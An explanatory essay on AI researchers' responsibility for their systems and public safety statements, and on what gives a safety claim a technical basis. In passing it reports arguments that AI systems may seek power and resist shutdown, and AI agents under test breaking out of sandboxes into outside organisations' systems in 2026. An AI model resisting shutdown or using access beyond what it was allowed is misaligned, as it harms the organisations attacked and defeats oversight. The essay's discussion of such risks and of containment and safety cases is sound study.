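# The public responsibility of AI researchers and the technical basis of their disagreements about AI safety

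## The question and the terms it uses

AI safety is the prevention of serious harm from artificial intelligence systems, whether through accident, misuse or people losing control of a system. AI researchers develop or study AI methods in universities, companies and institutes, and they disagree sharply about how large the danger is. Some of them think that advanced AI poses an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or an equally permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Others regard this as speculation that distracts from harms already under way. Because most people cannot check either view, some argue that researchers bear a special responsibility for the consequences of their systems, and that whatever they say about safety, alarming or reassuring, must rest on technical grounds, though both claims have serious opponents.

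Some public bodies now call much of this work AI security. The British government, for example, renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025. But in computing, security has long meant protection against attacks, and it is clearer to keep the word for that. It is a security failure if a thief copies a model from a company's servers, and a safety failure if the model gives an honest user dangerous medical advice. A single event can be both, as in 2026, when AI agents under test broke into the systems of outside organisations. These break-ins made the question of whom to believe more urgent.

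### Krueger's complaint

One well-known version of the charge that researchers talk about safety without having done the work came from inside the field. David Krueger (2023) criticized his own colleagues in *Why do some AI researchers dismiss the potential risks to humanity?*, a comment piece that *New Scientist* also ran under the title *Facing AI extinction*. He was then an assistant professor at the University of Cambridge, where, according to CBS News, his group worked on deep learning, the neural-network method behind current AI systems.

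Before 2012, Krueger wrote, he knew the arguments that AI systems would seek power and resist shutdown, but he assumed that researchers had good reasons not to worry. After ten years in the field, he had come to think instead that the main reasons were "cultural and historical". Several waves of hype had come to nothing, and by 2012 most researchers had stopped asking what would happen if they succeeded in replicating human intelligence. They worked on narrower tasks such as autonomous driving. When people outside the field raised the old worry again, researchers were too quick to call them ignorant, though in his experience researchers were themselves "often ignorant" of the arguments.

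Krueger argued that human intelligence let our species outcompete others for resources and drive many of them extinct, and that AI systems could do the same to us. He also argued that humans might not stay in charge of AI as a tool. He imagined a system with a 99 per cent chance of bringing its owner vast wealth and power, and a 1 per cent chance of slipping out of control and wiping out humanity. He thought many people might switch it on.

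This is one insider's testimony about other people's motives, and only surveys of what researchers know of the arguments can show how typical it is. A belief can also have a cultural origin and still be true. The demand applies to Krueger as well, so his article raises the problem for both camps. The comparison with extinct species is an analogy, and the 99-to-1 gamble is a point about human greed. Neither describes how a particular kind of AI system would escape human control. He conceded that existential risk is more speculative than present concerns such as bias, and he noted that no safe experiment could settle whether a system would kill everyone, which is one reason people dismiss the concern.

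### The argument in premises

Behind the complaint lies a more general argument about what researchers owe the public. Spelled out, it runs like this:

1. Members of the public cannot assess for themselves whether AI systems are safe.
2. They therefore rely on AI researchers.
3. AI researchers know this, and often invite it.
4. Anyone who invites others to rely on them in a matter of safety owes those people care, both in what they build and in what they say.
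5. So AI researchers' statements about safety must rest on technical grounds.

"Technical grounds" here means a stated mechanism, with its assumptions and evidence, that other specialists can check and that could turn out wrong.

### Relying on people one cannot check

Philosophers use the term epistemic dependence for the public's position, in which people must take a claim on an expert's word because they cannot assess the evidence. *Epistemic Dependence* (Hardwig, 1985) describes a layperson who has not done the inquiry behind a belief, is not competent to do it, cannot judge the merits of the expert's evidence and may not even understand it. A layperson can be in this position with AI. Someone who uses a chatbot every day will notice when it gets a date wrong, but they cannot learn from ordinary use whether the model would help a stranger make a pathogen, or whether it behaves differently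 when nobody is watching. The textbook chapter *Ethics & Professional Responsibility* gives the more familiar example of a person who knows no structural engineering, cannot tell whether a bridge is safe to cross and has to trust the engineers who designed and inspected it.

Hardwig thought that such a person can still believe rationally, because they have good reason to think that the expert has good reasons. He argued that a person who insisted on checking everything alone would end up with cruder beliefs than one who deferred. But Hardwig also thought a layperson may reasonably refuse to defer if the expert has a stake in the outcome, is lying, or is giving in to pressure from others in the field. These suspicions matter more for the public, who mostly have to judge the person making an argument, than for specialists, who can test the argument itself.

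Experts are also laypeople in much of their own field. Hardwig's example was a particle-physics paper with 99 authors, many of whom would not know how their colleagues had arrived at a given number in it. Something similar must hold in AI. A computer vision specialist who assures an audience that no AI system will ever resist shutdown may just be repeating what colleagues say in casual conversation. Krueger suspected something close to this.

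Hardwig granted that when experts disagree, a layperson has no method for deciding between them and should suspend belief where possible. Alvin Goldman was somewhat more hopeful. In *Experts* (2001), he listed five kinds of evidence that a novice might use to choose between rival experts: the arguments they put forward, agreement from further experts, credentials and other appraisals by people qualified to give them, signs of interest or bias, and past track record. He acknowledged that this evidence is hard to use, because specialists' arguments consist largely of statements that a novice cannot check, and agreement among many experts adds little if they all took their opinion from the same few leaders.

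The evidence on how far people rely on researchers is mixed. *Public Attitudes to R&D* (2026), a British study of attitudes to research in general by the science advocacy group CaSE, found that participants in focus groups and interviews wanted researchers to talk about research because they are the "experts", but recognised that researchers might be biased. A US survey on AI by the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, found that university AI researchers were among the sources people trusted for guidance on safety, but that one adult in five trusted nobody. *AI perceived more negatively than climate science or science in general* (2025), from the Annenberg Public Policy Center of the University of Pennsylvania, reports that Americans viewed AI scientists more negatively than climate scientists or scientists in general, chiefly because they doubted AI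 scientists' prudence.

All of this is consistent with the premise that the public relies on researchers, because people can rely on someone they don't trust. A passenger who distrusts an airline still depends on its mechanics once the plane has taken off. Likewise, people who trust no AI researcher will still live with the systems that AI researchers build. One part of the argument does not apply to them, however, because researchers' false statements cannot mislead people who never believed them.

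Researchers on both sides have openly invited reliance. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, released a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Its signatories, Sara Goudarzi (2023) reported in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, included Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Geoffrey Hinton, an emeritus professor at Toronto and a pioneer of the field. Krueger also signed. Kevin Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*, stressed how odd it was that industry leaders were warning the public about technology they were building themselves. A single sentence has no room to explain a mechanism or present evidence, so readers who took the statement seriously did so because of who had signed it.

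RMIT, an Australian university, also offered journalists the views of academics on the reassuring side. In its media release, *Claiming AI can lead to human extinction is an overreaction*, Lisa Given called the risk "highly speculative" and warned that such statements could create unnecessary panic. Here too the heading presented the speakers as AI experts, and most readers could only take their word for it.

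### Which researchers

The term "AI researchers" covers people whom the public has quite different reasons to believe. Goldman told novices to look for, among other things, expertise on the exact question and freedom from bias, but the researchers with more of that expertise are often less free from bias.

University academics usually have the least financial stake in the answer, which may be why the Future of Life Institute's respondents named them among the people they trusted. But many academics never see a company's unreleased systems or internal test results. Company scientists do, but working for the company affects what they tell the public, even when no one lies. Hinton left Google in 2023 so that he could speak freely about his concerns, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Big names in AI warn of risk of extinction from technology* (2023). If a scientist of his standing felt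 he had to resign first, the silence of more junior colleagues is weak evidence that they have no worries.

Safety researchers, who study how AI systems cause harm and how to prevent it, work in companies, universities and nonprofits. They are the most likely to know the arguments about existential risk in detail. They are also self-selected, since people who find the risk negligible have little reason to make a career of studying it. Their funding also depends on others taking the risk seriously. A layperson should therefore give their agreement somewhat less weight, much as Goldman discounted agreement among a leader's followers.

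Executives with a research past, such as Hassabis, are the hardest to classify. They may know more than anyone about what their company is about to build, and they speak with a scientist's authority while answering to investors or a parent company. Caroline Whitbeck (2004), in *Responsibility and Creativity in Engineering*, drew on a distinction between official and professional responsibility. Official responsibility passes to whoever holds the post next, while professional responsibility stays with the person, so someone still has a duty to draw attention to safety problems even if their job description conflicts with it. Listeners cannot always tell in which capacity an executive is speaking.

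### Responsibility for systems and for statements

The word "responsibility" has two senses here. Backward-looking responsibility is usually about blame, as when people ask who was responsible for an accident. Forward-looking responsibility is a duty to bring something about, such as engineers' responsibility for public safety. Whitbeck observed that this second kind specifies an end to achieve but not the acts that will achieve it, which is why it calls for expert judgement. The argument about AI researchers concerns forward-looking responsibility, which can apply before anything has gone wrong.

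A special responsibility is one that a person has because of a role, knowledge or power that others lack, on top of the duties everyone has. In a later essay, *Toward an ethics of expertise*, Hardwig traced professionals' special responsibilities mainly to the social position that their presumed expertise gives them. Many specialists already assign something similar to the makers of AI. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, participants rated how much responsibility various actors bear for addressing each risk. They rated developers of general-purpose AI highest, followed closely by governments, regulators and standards bodies, and gave users and people affected by AI a "moderate" share at most. These ratings are limited evidence that AI researchers have a special responsibility. The study defined responsibility as a mixture of obligation,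 capability and causal influence, so a high score may partly reflect developers' ability to act. The actors were also mainly organisations, so the ratings don't show how much responsibility falls on any one researcher.

Under the argument, researchers owe care both in the systems they build and, separately, in the statements they make. Suppose a company scientist spends a year testing a model that advises hospital pharmacists. She finds that it confuses two drugs and delays the release until her team has fixed the fault. A radio presenter then asks her whether AI could ever threaten human survival, and she replies that the idea is nonsense, although she has never read the arguments for it. She has met her responsibility for the system but not for the statement, even if the idea does turn out to be nonsense, because her listeners took her answer for an informed one. A colleague who published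 an accurate warning about the drug fault but released the model anyway would have failed in their responsibility for the system.

The duty about statements has a parallel in law. In *Garcia v. Superior Court*, a California case, the children of a murdered woman sued a parole officer. They alleged that he knew a parolee had threatened to kill her but told her that the man would not come looking for her. Justice Edward Panelli (1990) wrote for the majority that the officer had no general duty to volunteer information, but that "the absence of a duty to speak does not entitle one to speak falsely". Once the officer chose to talk about the danger, he had to take reasonable care, because a member of the public might well suppose that he had special knowledge. A speaker can be careless in checking whether the information is accurate or in how he communicates it. The court let the children amend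 their claim because they had not yet alleged that their mother believed the officer.

The legal scholar Mark Gergen, in *Negligent Misrepresentation as Contract*, argues that invited reliance is the core of this area of law, though he admits that common-law countries classify it differently. The parallel with AI researchers is partial. The parole officer spoke to one identifiable woman about one man, whereas a researcher on the radio speaks to everybody about a technology. In Canada, according to UBC Wiki's *Negligence Misrepresentation*, a listener's reasonable reliance extends only to the purpose for which the speaker made the statement, and a passing remark in an interview may have no definite purpose. Liability in the California case also required false information and physical harm. The moral duty in the argument is wider, since carelessness alone breaches it.

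Writers on AI have begun to treat public communication as a separate duty. *Principles for Responsible AI Consciousness Research* (2025), a set of guidelines for organisations that study whether AI systems could be conscious, includes a principle on communication that rules out both overconfident claims and overconfident dismissals. *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* (2026), a philosophical paper on the language of AI, says that researchers and developers, especially those at powerful companies, have a particularly important role in shaping the terms in which the public understands these systems, a responsibility they share with journalists.

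The argument still needs a step from owing care to owing technical grounds. Gordon Barnes makes the general case for this step in *The Abuse of Expertise and the Problem with Public Economics*. He imagines a mechanic who believes that Americans should buy American cars. A customer who does not share this belief asks which of two cars will suit her better, and the mechanic recommends the American one, knowing that it is slightly worse for her purposes. She follows his advice because she trusts his knowledge of cars, without realising that the advice rests on his patriotism. Barnes concludes that recognised experts, when they speak as experts, must give advice for reasons that come from their expertise or that their audience shares, though he allows that stronger considerations can sometimes override this duty.

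Barnes's rule supports the demand for technical grounds but also loosens it. A researcher who calls a system "safe enough" combines a finding about how often it fails with a judgement about how much failure people should accept. Expertise in machine learning can supply the finding, but it gives her no special authority over the judgement. The rule still allows her to appeal to that judgement if her audience shares it, and if she is unsure whether they do, she can state it openly and let them decide. It does not allow her to present her own tolerance for risk, or dread of it, as a technical result.

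## Arguments for and against a special responsibility

One possible view is that AI researchers have the same duties as everyone else and merely apply them to unusual work. The philosopher of science Heather Douglas defended roughly this position for scientists in general in *The Moral Responsibilities of Scientists* (2003). She concluded that the job of finding things out does not release scientists from the ordinary duty to think about whom they might hurt.

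### Recklessness, negligence and the scientist's role

Everyone has general responsibilities as a human being, and particular roles usually add more. New parents owe their child a great deal and still owe everybody else as much as before. Occasionally a role removes a duty, as when a defence lawyer need not report a past crime that a client confesses. Douglas thought that anyone else who learned of the crime should report it, and she argued that the lawyer's exemption works only because the justice system gives other people the job of uncovering crime. In science, nobody else has the job of thinking through the consequences of a scientist's experiment.

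The most relevant general duty is to avoid reckless and negligent harm. Douglas took her definitions from the legal philosopher Joel Feinberg. People are reckless if they knowingly create an unreasonable risk, and negligent if they create one unknowingly but should have known. Someone who sets fire to a field in a dry summer to clear the brush is negligent if they never thought about how to control the fire, and reckless if they knew the danger and lit it anyway. The risk has to be unreasonable in either case, so a driver who speeds to get an injured person to hospital is not reckless.

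It is hard to say how much foresight to expect of someone. The usual test is what a reasonable person would have done. Douglas thought this test might be easier to apply to scientists than to the general public, because scientists work in close communities that routinely discuss the implications of their work. For example, if an AI researcher's colleagues have spent years publishing on how chatbots leak personal data, she can't excuse herself by saying she never thought of the problem.

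Douglas thought scientists have the same kind of duty as motorists, and she said explicitly that it does not arise from the power of science. The duty demands more of scientists because they can do more harm, and in less familiar situations. Strictly speaking, then, it is not a special responsibility. Someone who denies that AI researchers have special duties still has to explain why they would be exempt from ordinary ones.

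### Four grounds for something more

People who think researchers owe more than this usually appeal to their foresight, their causal power over the technology, the public's trust, or the privileges society grants to professions.

The classic example of superior foresight comes from the first test of a plutonium bomb. Some of the physicists had worried that the explosion might start a chain reaction in the atmosphere and end human life. Hans Bethe determined that such a reaction was impossible. Douglas asked who else but the scientists on the project could have thought of the danger and ruled it out.

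But Bethe's advantage was in physics. Oppenheimer (1948), in *Physics in the Contemporary World*, warned that scientists who turn to social problems have no equivalent of their experimental techniques, so their mistakes can go undetected. An AI researcher can foresee better than most people that a language model will invent legal citations, but a judge may know better how that will affect the courts. Similarly, with existential risk, AI specialists are the right people to judge whether a system would resist being shut down, but not whether governments would let a company build such a system. So researchers' foresight supports a special duty concerning how systems behave, and a much weaker one concerning how society will respond.

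Causal power is spread widely, because AI products need investors and chip manufacturers as well as researchers. Causal power is also uneven within the field. A company's chief scientist may decide which model to build next, while a doctoral student who catalogues that model's errors has hardly any influence on it, though she may understand the dangers better. Foresight and causal power therefore often belong to different people.

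The public's dependence on AI researchers is a better ground for a special responsibility than its trust in them, because people can depend on researchers they do not trust. If trust created the duty, a company could reduce its obligations by losing the public's trust. Americans' doubts about AI scientists' prudence do not mean that AI scientists owe them less care. In Ipsos' *Debating Responsible AI* (2023), a British expert complained that technology leaders expect the public to trust them "based on promise alone", without showing people what risks the companies are managing.

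The last argument is that society lets some professions regulate themselves, and they must deserve that right in return. Teaching material from the Online Ethics Center quotes a book on scientific ethics that says public trust sustains this right, and that professions foster the trust by reflecting on their own ethics. The argument fits doctors better than AI researchers, who generally need no licence to practise. But many AI researchers do have the valuable privilege of choosing their own problems and methods with little interference.

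Douglas built a more convincing argument on that autonomy. Somebody has to consider the consequences of research, and if scientists will not, others must. Important choices arise throughout a project, for example in interpreting ambiguous data, so the overseers would have to follow the work at every stage and have the authority to change it. Scientists who want to keep making these choices must therefore consider the consequences themselves. This argument does not depend on a licence or a historical bargain, but it applies only to people who have some autonomy, and an engineer whose manager tells her which model to train and by when may not have much.

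### AI experts as a collective

In *Distribution of responsibility for AI development* (2025), Maria Hedlund and Erik Persson of Lund University examined how experts themselves would divide the responsibility for steering AI towards safety and democracy. They had argued in an earlier theoretical paper, *Expert responsibility in AI development*, that AI experts, as a professional collective, are responsible "to some extent" for those consequences of AI that they could foresee. By AI experts they meant people with first-hand knowledge of the technology, including academics and programmers.

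Besides the risk of error, the Lund pair considered harm from technology that works exactly as intended. A social media company's recommendation algorithm shows people more of what they already like, so that they stay longer and see more advertisements. It may also keep them from seeing opposing views, which would be bad for democratic debate, though the strength of this effect is disputed. A freelance programmer who wrote one part of the algorithm could hardly have foreseen its effect on a whole society. But the experts together might have foreseen it if they had pooled what they knew, so the pair assigned the responsibility to the collective.

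Experts can escape responsibility by claiming that they could not have foreseen a harm, and the public cannot check this. Hedlund and Persson replied that experts must make a reasonable effort to find out, even if neither the law nor their manager requires it. They contrasted Twitter with Facebook. Twitter commissioned and published a study that found its ranking algorithm amplified the political right more than the left. Facebook's leadership, according to the testimony of its former product manager Frances Haugen, knew that its algorithms did harm and misled the public about it.

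It is less clear who should carry out a collective duty. A company can decide to look for a certain harm and assign people to do it, but AI experts have no organization to which they all belong, and confidentiality agreements prevent many of them from pooling their knowledge. In practice the duty would have to fall on particular laboratories, conferences and individuals, and calling it collective does not settle how to divide it among them.

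### Bridgman's case for leaving scientists alone

In 1947, two years after the bombing of Hiroshima, the Harvard physicist and Nobel laureate Percy Bridgman argued against imposing duties to society on scientists. He wrote that understanding nature takes everything we have, so scientists can accept no handicaps, and that "artificial limitations of tools or subject matter are unthinkable". Douglas reads him as holding that scientific knowledge is so valuable that society must give up its other moral claims on the people who produce it. Scientists would then be free to choose their own work and would not have to consider its consequences outside science.

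Douglas had two replies. First, nobody believes that knowledge outweighs everything else. Controlled experiments on people might be the only way to learn fully what industrial chemicals do to the body, but parents would not volunteer their children for such experiments. Second, outsiders can sometimes control a technology, but they have much less control over knowledge, which can change how people see themselves and what they can do as soon as it exists.

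She conceded that reflection may slow science down. A follower of Bridgman could reply that scientists predict social consequences so badly that the delay achieves very little. That is a serious reply when the research is basic, such as a mathematical study of why neural networks learn at all. It is weaker for a team preparing a chatbot for sale, since Bridgman was defending the attempt to understand nature.

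Bridgman accepted that special knowledge can give someone a reason to speak up. In *Reflections of a Physicist* (1950, quoted in Today in Science History), he wrote that scientists appreciate certain aspects of the relation between science and society better than anyone else, and that if they do not insist on them, no one will. He may have been thinking mainly of science's need for freedom. As Douglas (2021) pointed out in *Scientific freedom and social responsibility*, opinion has since moved away from his view of scientific freedom, but much of the system for overseeing research still reflects an older understanding.

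### "Society decides how to use it"

A more modest objection appeals to a division of labour. In the University of Waterloo's *When should innovation take an ethical pause* (2014), Douglas described scientists who say they just develop the technology and its use is up to society. This is sometimes a good answer, but like the comparison with the defence lawyer, it works only if someone else is actually doing the other job. If a company releases a new kind of AI system before any regulator has examined it, the developers are for a while the only people who could have thought about its uses.

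AI companies and their defenders argue that generative AI is a "general-purpose technology" and that its providers should not have to answer for what customers do with it. In *Moral and Legal Responsibility for General-Purpose Technologies*, Grimmelmann and Widder find this argument intuitive at first but then puzzling, since it is not obvious why a technology's good uses should cancel its harmful ones. They identify six factors that explain when the argument is persuasive.

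Continuing control over a product seems important to whether its maker has a special responsibility. A steelmaker no longer sees how its steel is used once it leaves the mill, whereas a company that runs a chatbot on its own servers handles every request and can refuse some of them. A laboratory that publishes a model for anyone to download gives up most of this control, so it has to consider the risks before it publishes.

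Responsibility can also shift to individual users. In *How Shifting Responsibility for AI Harms Undermines Democratic Accountability*, Maitra, Lang and Hernández Jurado (2025) discuss the anger of Taylor Swift's fans at her alleged use of AI in a music video. They argue that moralising about individual use of AI lets corporations and governments off too lightly, much as people who criticised Greta Thunberg over plastic bottles missed the structural causes of climate change.

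### Uses that nobody foresaw

Science for Peace, a Canadian organisation, lists the common objection that responsibility in research does not exist because researchers cannot foresee how people will use their results. The premise is often true. The US military built on research by the American plant biologist Arthur Galston when it later developed Agent Orange, the herbicide it sprayed in the Vietnam War. Galston campaigned against the spraying when he found out, and he and others persuaded President Nixon to end it in 1970. He had once believed that scientists could avoid having their work misused by choosing harmless projects, but he came to think that almost any finding can be misused and that a concerned scientist has to stay involved to the end.

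Nobody could fairly blame Galston for failing to predict Agent Orange, since negligence covers only what a person should have foreseen. But his forward-looking responsibility did not depend on blame. It began, or at least became much more pressing, when he learned what was happening.

People can foresee a harm without foreseeing its details. The developers of a program that writes fluent, personal emails can know that swindlers will use it, even if they cannot know which swindlers or on whom. Some AI researchers have heard the arguments about existential risk and rejected them. They can't say that they had no warning, but they can say that they considered the risk and found it negligible, and they may be right. Feinberg's account of negligence includes people who weigh a risk but misjudge it because they examined it hastily or did not want to see how large it was. If Krueger is right that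 many researchers dismissed arguments they barely knew, some of them were negligent in this sense, whether or not the arguments are correct.

### Many hands

Many people help make a modern AI system. One team collects the data, another trains the model, a third tests it, and a manager approves the release. If the system then harms someone, each of them can truthfully say that they controlled only a small part of it. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands in his work on government officials, and Helen Nissenbaum introduced it to computer ethics. The philosopher Ibo van de Poel describes it as a situation in which it is reasonable to hold the whole group responsible, but no individual in it meets the conditions for responsibility.

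In *Excuses, excuses*, Griffin, Green and Welie (2025) argue that AI developers are central to the business and science of AI but "marginalized as moral agents", and that this is morally unjustifiable. They examine the excuses that accompany this problem, using Arthur Applbaum's work on adversary roles, such as the lawyer's, and Alasdair MacIntyre's account of what professionals need in order to act as moral agents. From existing studies in which developers discussed their own moral agency, they conclude that developers see themselves as responsible for more than their role but have no robust community to which they could submit their choices for ethical scrutiny, and that many work in places that make it hard to act on their principles.

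Employers bear part of the responsibility. A developer with nobody to consult has some excuse for a bad decision, but no excuse for never asking what the system is for. In Maastricht University's *AI's moral architects*, Tricia Griffin said that we should treat developers as professionals who make moral decisions with their code. She also said that a robot apocalypse "is not nigh" and that technology executives have a financial incentive to suggest that human-level AI is close. So one can hold developers responsible for their work without believing that AI poses an existential risk.

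The objection also assumes that each person's responsibility shrinks as more people are involved. But if three lifeguards watch a child drown, each is fully responsible. When many people contribute to a harm, assigning blame afterwards is hard because investigators have to reconstruct what each person did and knew. The number of people involved is less of an obstacle to duties to prevent harm, since a tester can report a fault without knowing how much she would be to blame if she kept quiet.

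Groups can also divide these duties in advance. Politi (2024) argues in *The Collective Responsibilities of Science* that individual scientists may not know how to rank the duty to produce knowledge against the duty to serve society's needs, but that a research group with different kinds of members can reconcile the two. Douglas (2014) also separates the responsibilities of individuals from those of the scientific community, and minimum demands from ideals, in *The moral terrain of science*. Reporting a safety test honestly is a minimum demand on each person. The community has to run any system for sharing such results between rival companies, because no individual can do it alone.

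### Responsibility as power

Hedlund and Persson recognised that their conclusion raises a democratic problem, because AI experts who have to steer the technology need the power to do so, and nobody elected them. In a later seminar, listed on Chalmers' *AI Ethics* (2024) page, Hedlund asked whether this responsibility is "necessary but democratically undesirable". One of the experts interviewed by Ipsos similarly complained that when powerful people talk about responsible AI, they mostly mean "don't worry we'll take care of it", which is an antidemocratic idea of responsibility.

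Scientists of the atomic age had the same worry. In *The Real Responsibilities of the Scientist*, a 1956 address to peace organisations, Jacob Bronowski argued that such decisions belong to the nation, and he feared that scientists were becoming scapegoats. Oppenheimer wrote that studying physics does not make "philosopher-kings".

The usual reply is that a duty to inform does not include a right to decide. The two Lund researchers argued that being able to make a difference does not give someone the moral right to choose which difference to make. Experts should explain how the technology works and point out possible side effects, then leave the choice of values to public debate.

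This answers only part of the objection. Experts influence a decision by choosing which facts to present, and someone at a company has to decide what a chatbot will refuse to do. A laboratory makes a decision on the public's behalf whether it withholds a model that seems dangerous or releases it. The democratic objection is therefore a good reason to give outsiders a say in these decisions, but it doesn't justify researchers thinking less about consequences, since they would still have the same power over the technology.

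### Replaceability

Geoffrey Hinton told the *New York Times* in 2023 that he consoled himself with "the normal excuse" that if he had not done his work, somebody else would have. Many researchers could say the same, and the excuse has some merit, because one person's absence from a large field probably changes little.

Suppose that a researcher has found a method that will lead to harm of 100, in whatever units one likes, and that there is a 90 per cent chance that someone else would soon publish it if she did not. If she keeps quiet, there is a 10 per cent chance that she prevents all the harm and a 90 per cent chance that she only delays it. The expected difference that she makes by publishing is

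(0.1 × 100) + (0.9 × *E*) = 10 + 0.9*E*

where *E* is the additional harm that comes from the method arriving earlier. If *E* is 5, perhaps because defenders lose some months of preparation, the total is 14.5. This is much less than 100, and she is not wrong to notice that. But it is also well above zero. If the units are deaths, publishing still costs more than ten lives in expectation.

Now suppose that ten researchers, and nobody else, could each publish the method. Each estimates a 90 per cent chance that one of the other nine will publish, and that publishing it herself would add a little over 10 to the expected harm. Each decides that her career is worth more to her than that, and publishes. The harm is 100, and there would have been none if all ten had held back, yet each can say that it would very probably have happened anyway.

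The difference each researcher makes need not add up to the harm they cause together. At 90 per cent, each of the ten makes a difference of 10, and these happen to add up to the full 100. At 99 per cent, each would admit to a difference of only 1, or 10 in all, so nobody accepts responsibility for the other 90 units of harm.

The 90 per cent chance that someone else will publish depends on the other nine researchers' choices, so the excuse is strongest when everybody uses it. If the nine decide independently, 90 per cent corresponds to a chance of about 23 per cent that any given one of them will publish. If each became more reluctant and that figure fell to 5 per cent, the chance that at least one would publish would drop to about 37 per cent. Leaving aside timing, the tenth researcher's decision would then change the chance of publication by 63 percentage points instead of 10.

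Replaceability also discounts the good that a researcher does. If a method causes 100 units of harm and 20 of benefit, but somebody else would probably have developed it anyway, her share might be 10 units of harm and 2 of benefit, which is the same ratio. Her salary and reputation are not discounted, because they would have gone to someone else if she had not done the work.

A better argument for publishing is that a rival would otherwise do the work less carefully. For example, a researcher's version, with safeguards, might lead to 60 units of harm, and a rival's to 100. If she publishes first and the rival then has no reason to, the expected harm is 60. If she holds back and the rival has a 90 per cent chance of publishing, the expected harm is 90, so she ought to publish. But if that chance is really 50 per cent, holding back reduces the expected harm to 50, and she should not publish.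 She has a personal interest in believing the higher probability, so other people should want to see her evidence for it.

Even an accurate estimate would not settle whether she had acted wrongly. A driver who races through a village for fun is reckless even if another driver was about to do the same. The excuse also applies much better to building a system than to warning people about it, because a rival can publish the same method, but nobody else can report a fault that only one team has seen in its own model. Science for Peace mentions the suggestion that scientists with a troubled conscience can change fields. But if they are as replaceable as the excuse assumes, their leaving will not change much, and they may do more good by staying and speaking up.

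## What it means for a safety claim to have a technical basis

A tester who reports that a model leaked personal data in 3 of 200 trials has told other specialists what to look for and how they could prove her wrong. A colleague who has only a bad feeling about the model may be right, but other specialists have no way to check. Most public statements about AI safety fall somewhere between these two.

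### Seven kinds of ground

The grounds for a safety claim differ in how directly other specialists could test them. Proof is the most directly testable, followed by experiment, engineering analysis, extrapolation from a model, analogy, intuition and appeal to authority. This order is rough, and a careful analogy may be worth more than a sloppy experiment.

Proofs about AI systems exist, but they are narrow. Researchers can sometimes prove that a small image classifier's answer will stay the same as long as no pixel changes by more than a certain amount. A mistake in the proof would undermine the claim. More often, the proof is sound but the assumption about pixel changes fails in practice. For example, an attacker might rotate the picture, which changes many pixels by more than the proof allows.

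An experiment shows what a system did under certain conditions, so a safety claim based on it fails if the system behaves differently in use. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that when the company let some of its staff use a model trained for long tasks, the model failed in ways that the existing tests had not captured. OpenAI suspended access, wrote new tests based on the failures and later restored limited access.

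Engineering analysis means reasoning from how a system is built to how it will behave. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company trains its models in sandboxes, which are closed-off computing environments, and adds virtual machines and a network cut off from the internet, so that if one layer fails, another should hold. A route through all the layers, or a single fault that opens several of them, would refute this argument. OpenAI has its strongest models search for such routes. It learned not to rely on sandboxing alone when its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026.

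Some forecasts of human-level AI extrapolate from a model of the brain. They assume that such a system would need about as many computations as a human brain, and that we know roughly how many that is. The forecast would be refuted if a system matched people with far less computation, or fell far short of them with far more. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, find these assumptions much shakier than the ones behind estimates of asteroid risk. They add that none of this establishes whether people would lose control of the system.

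In *But experts don’t all agree about the risks!*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue by analogy with imagined physicists who can grow nuclear bombs without understanding how the bombs work. A critic can refute an analogy by finding a difference that matters, and might point out here that developers can run a language model thousands of times and study its answers before they release it, which nobody can do with a bomb.

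A safety claim based on intuition is harder to refute than one with a technical basis. IBTimes Australia's *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* reports that Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC in September 2026 that a 10 per cent chance of AI killing everyone within a decade was "not an unreasonable estimate", but also that nobody knows how to estimate it. He named some ways it could happen, such as engineered viruses, but the number does not follow from them. Humanity's survival to 2036 would not refute his estimate, because he thought survival much more likely than extinction.

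Someone who appeals to authority asks the audience to believe a claim because of who believes it. Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned and wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone. His post had 156 million views, according to The News International's *Can we really prevent an AI extinction event?* (2026), and Evan Hubinger, a safety lead at Anthropic, confirmed what he said. A survey of the two companies' staff could refute Coxon's claim about what they believe but could not show whether they are right. A professor who tells a radio audience that the idea is science fiction, without giving reasons, is also relying on authority.

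### How a safety case works

Most serious safety claims need several of these grounds together. A safety case is a way to combine them. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes it as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context.

Suppose a company wants to show that its model is safe enough to help pharmacists at a particular hospital check prescriptions. That is the top claim, and the hospital and the task are its context. The company then splits the top claim into smaller ones, which might be that the model rarely misses a dangerous dose, that pharmacists usually notice when it misses one, and that the software cannot change a prescription without a pharmacist's approval. Test results could support the first claim, a trial with pharmacists the second, and an inspection of the code the third. The company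 also has to explain why the smaller claims together establish the top one.

A reviewer can dispute the evidence for a safety claim, or accept all of it and dispute the reasoning. For example, a one-week trial could make pharmacists seem more watchful than they would be later, because after a year with a reliable model they may stop looking for its mistakes. A critic who points this out has refuted part of the case for safety without having to show that the model is dangerous.

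On 28 September 2026 OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which concerned reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and learns from the scores it gets. OpenAI wrote that "structured safety documentation should be required" before continuing any such training run on a frontier model (one of the most capable). Ideally this documentation would amount to a safety case, but OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admitted that it would be hard to make them as rigorous as in aviation or nuclear power.

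The guidelines cover the training itself, containment of the model and live monitoring. *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, by Bu Shuqing, a reporter for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, describes how they work. Someone other than the case's author writes a dissent report that looks for holes in the argument, and the training team has to respond. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and any one of them can stop the run. If nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time, training pauses automatically. The company also has to be ready to pause every affected run if someone finds a problem that could invalidate the case, such as a new security hole. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out that the guidelines do not cover use of the model after training, whether by the company or its customers.

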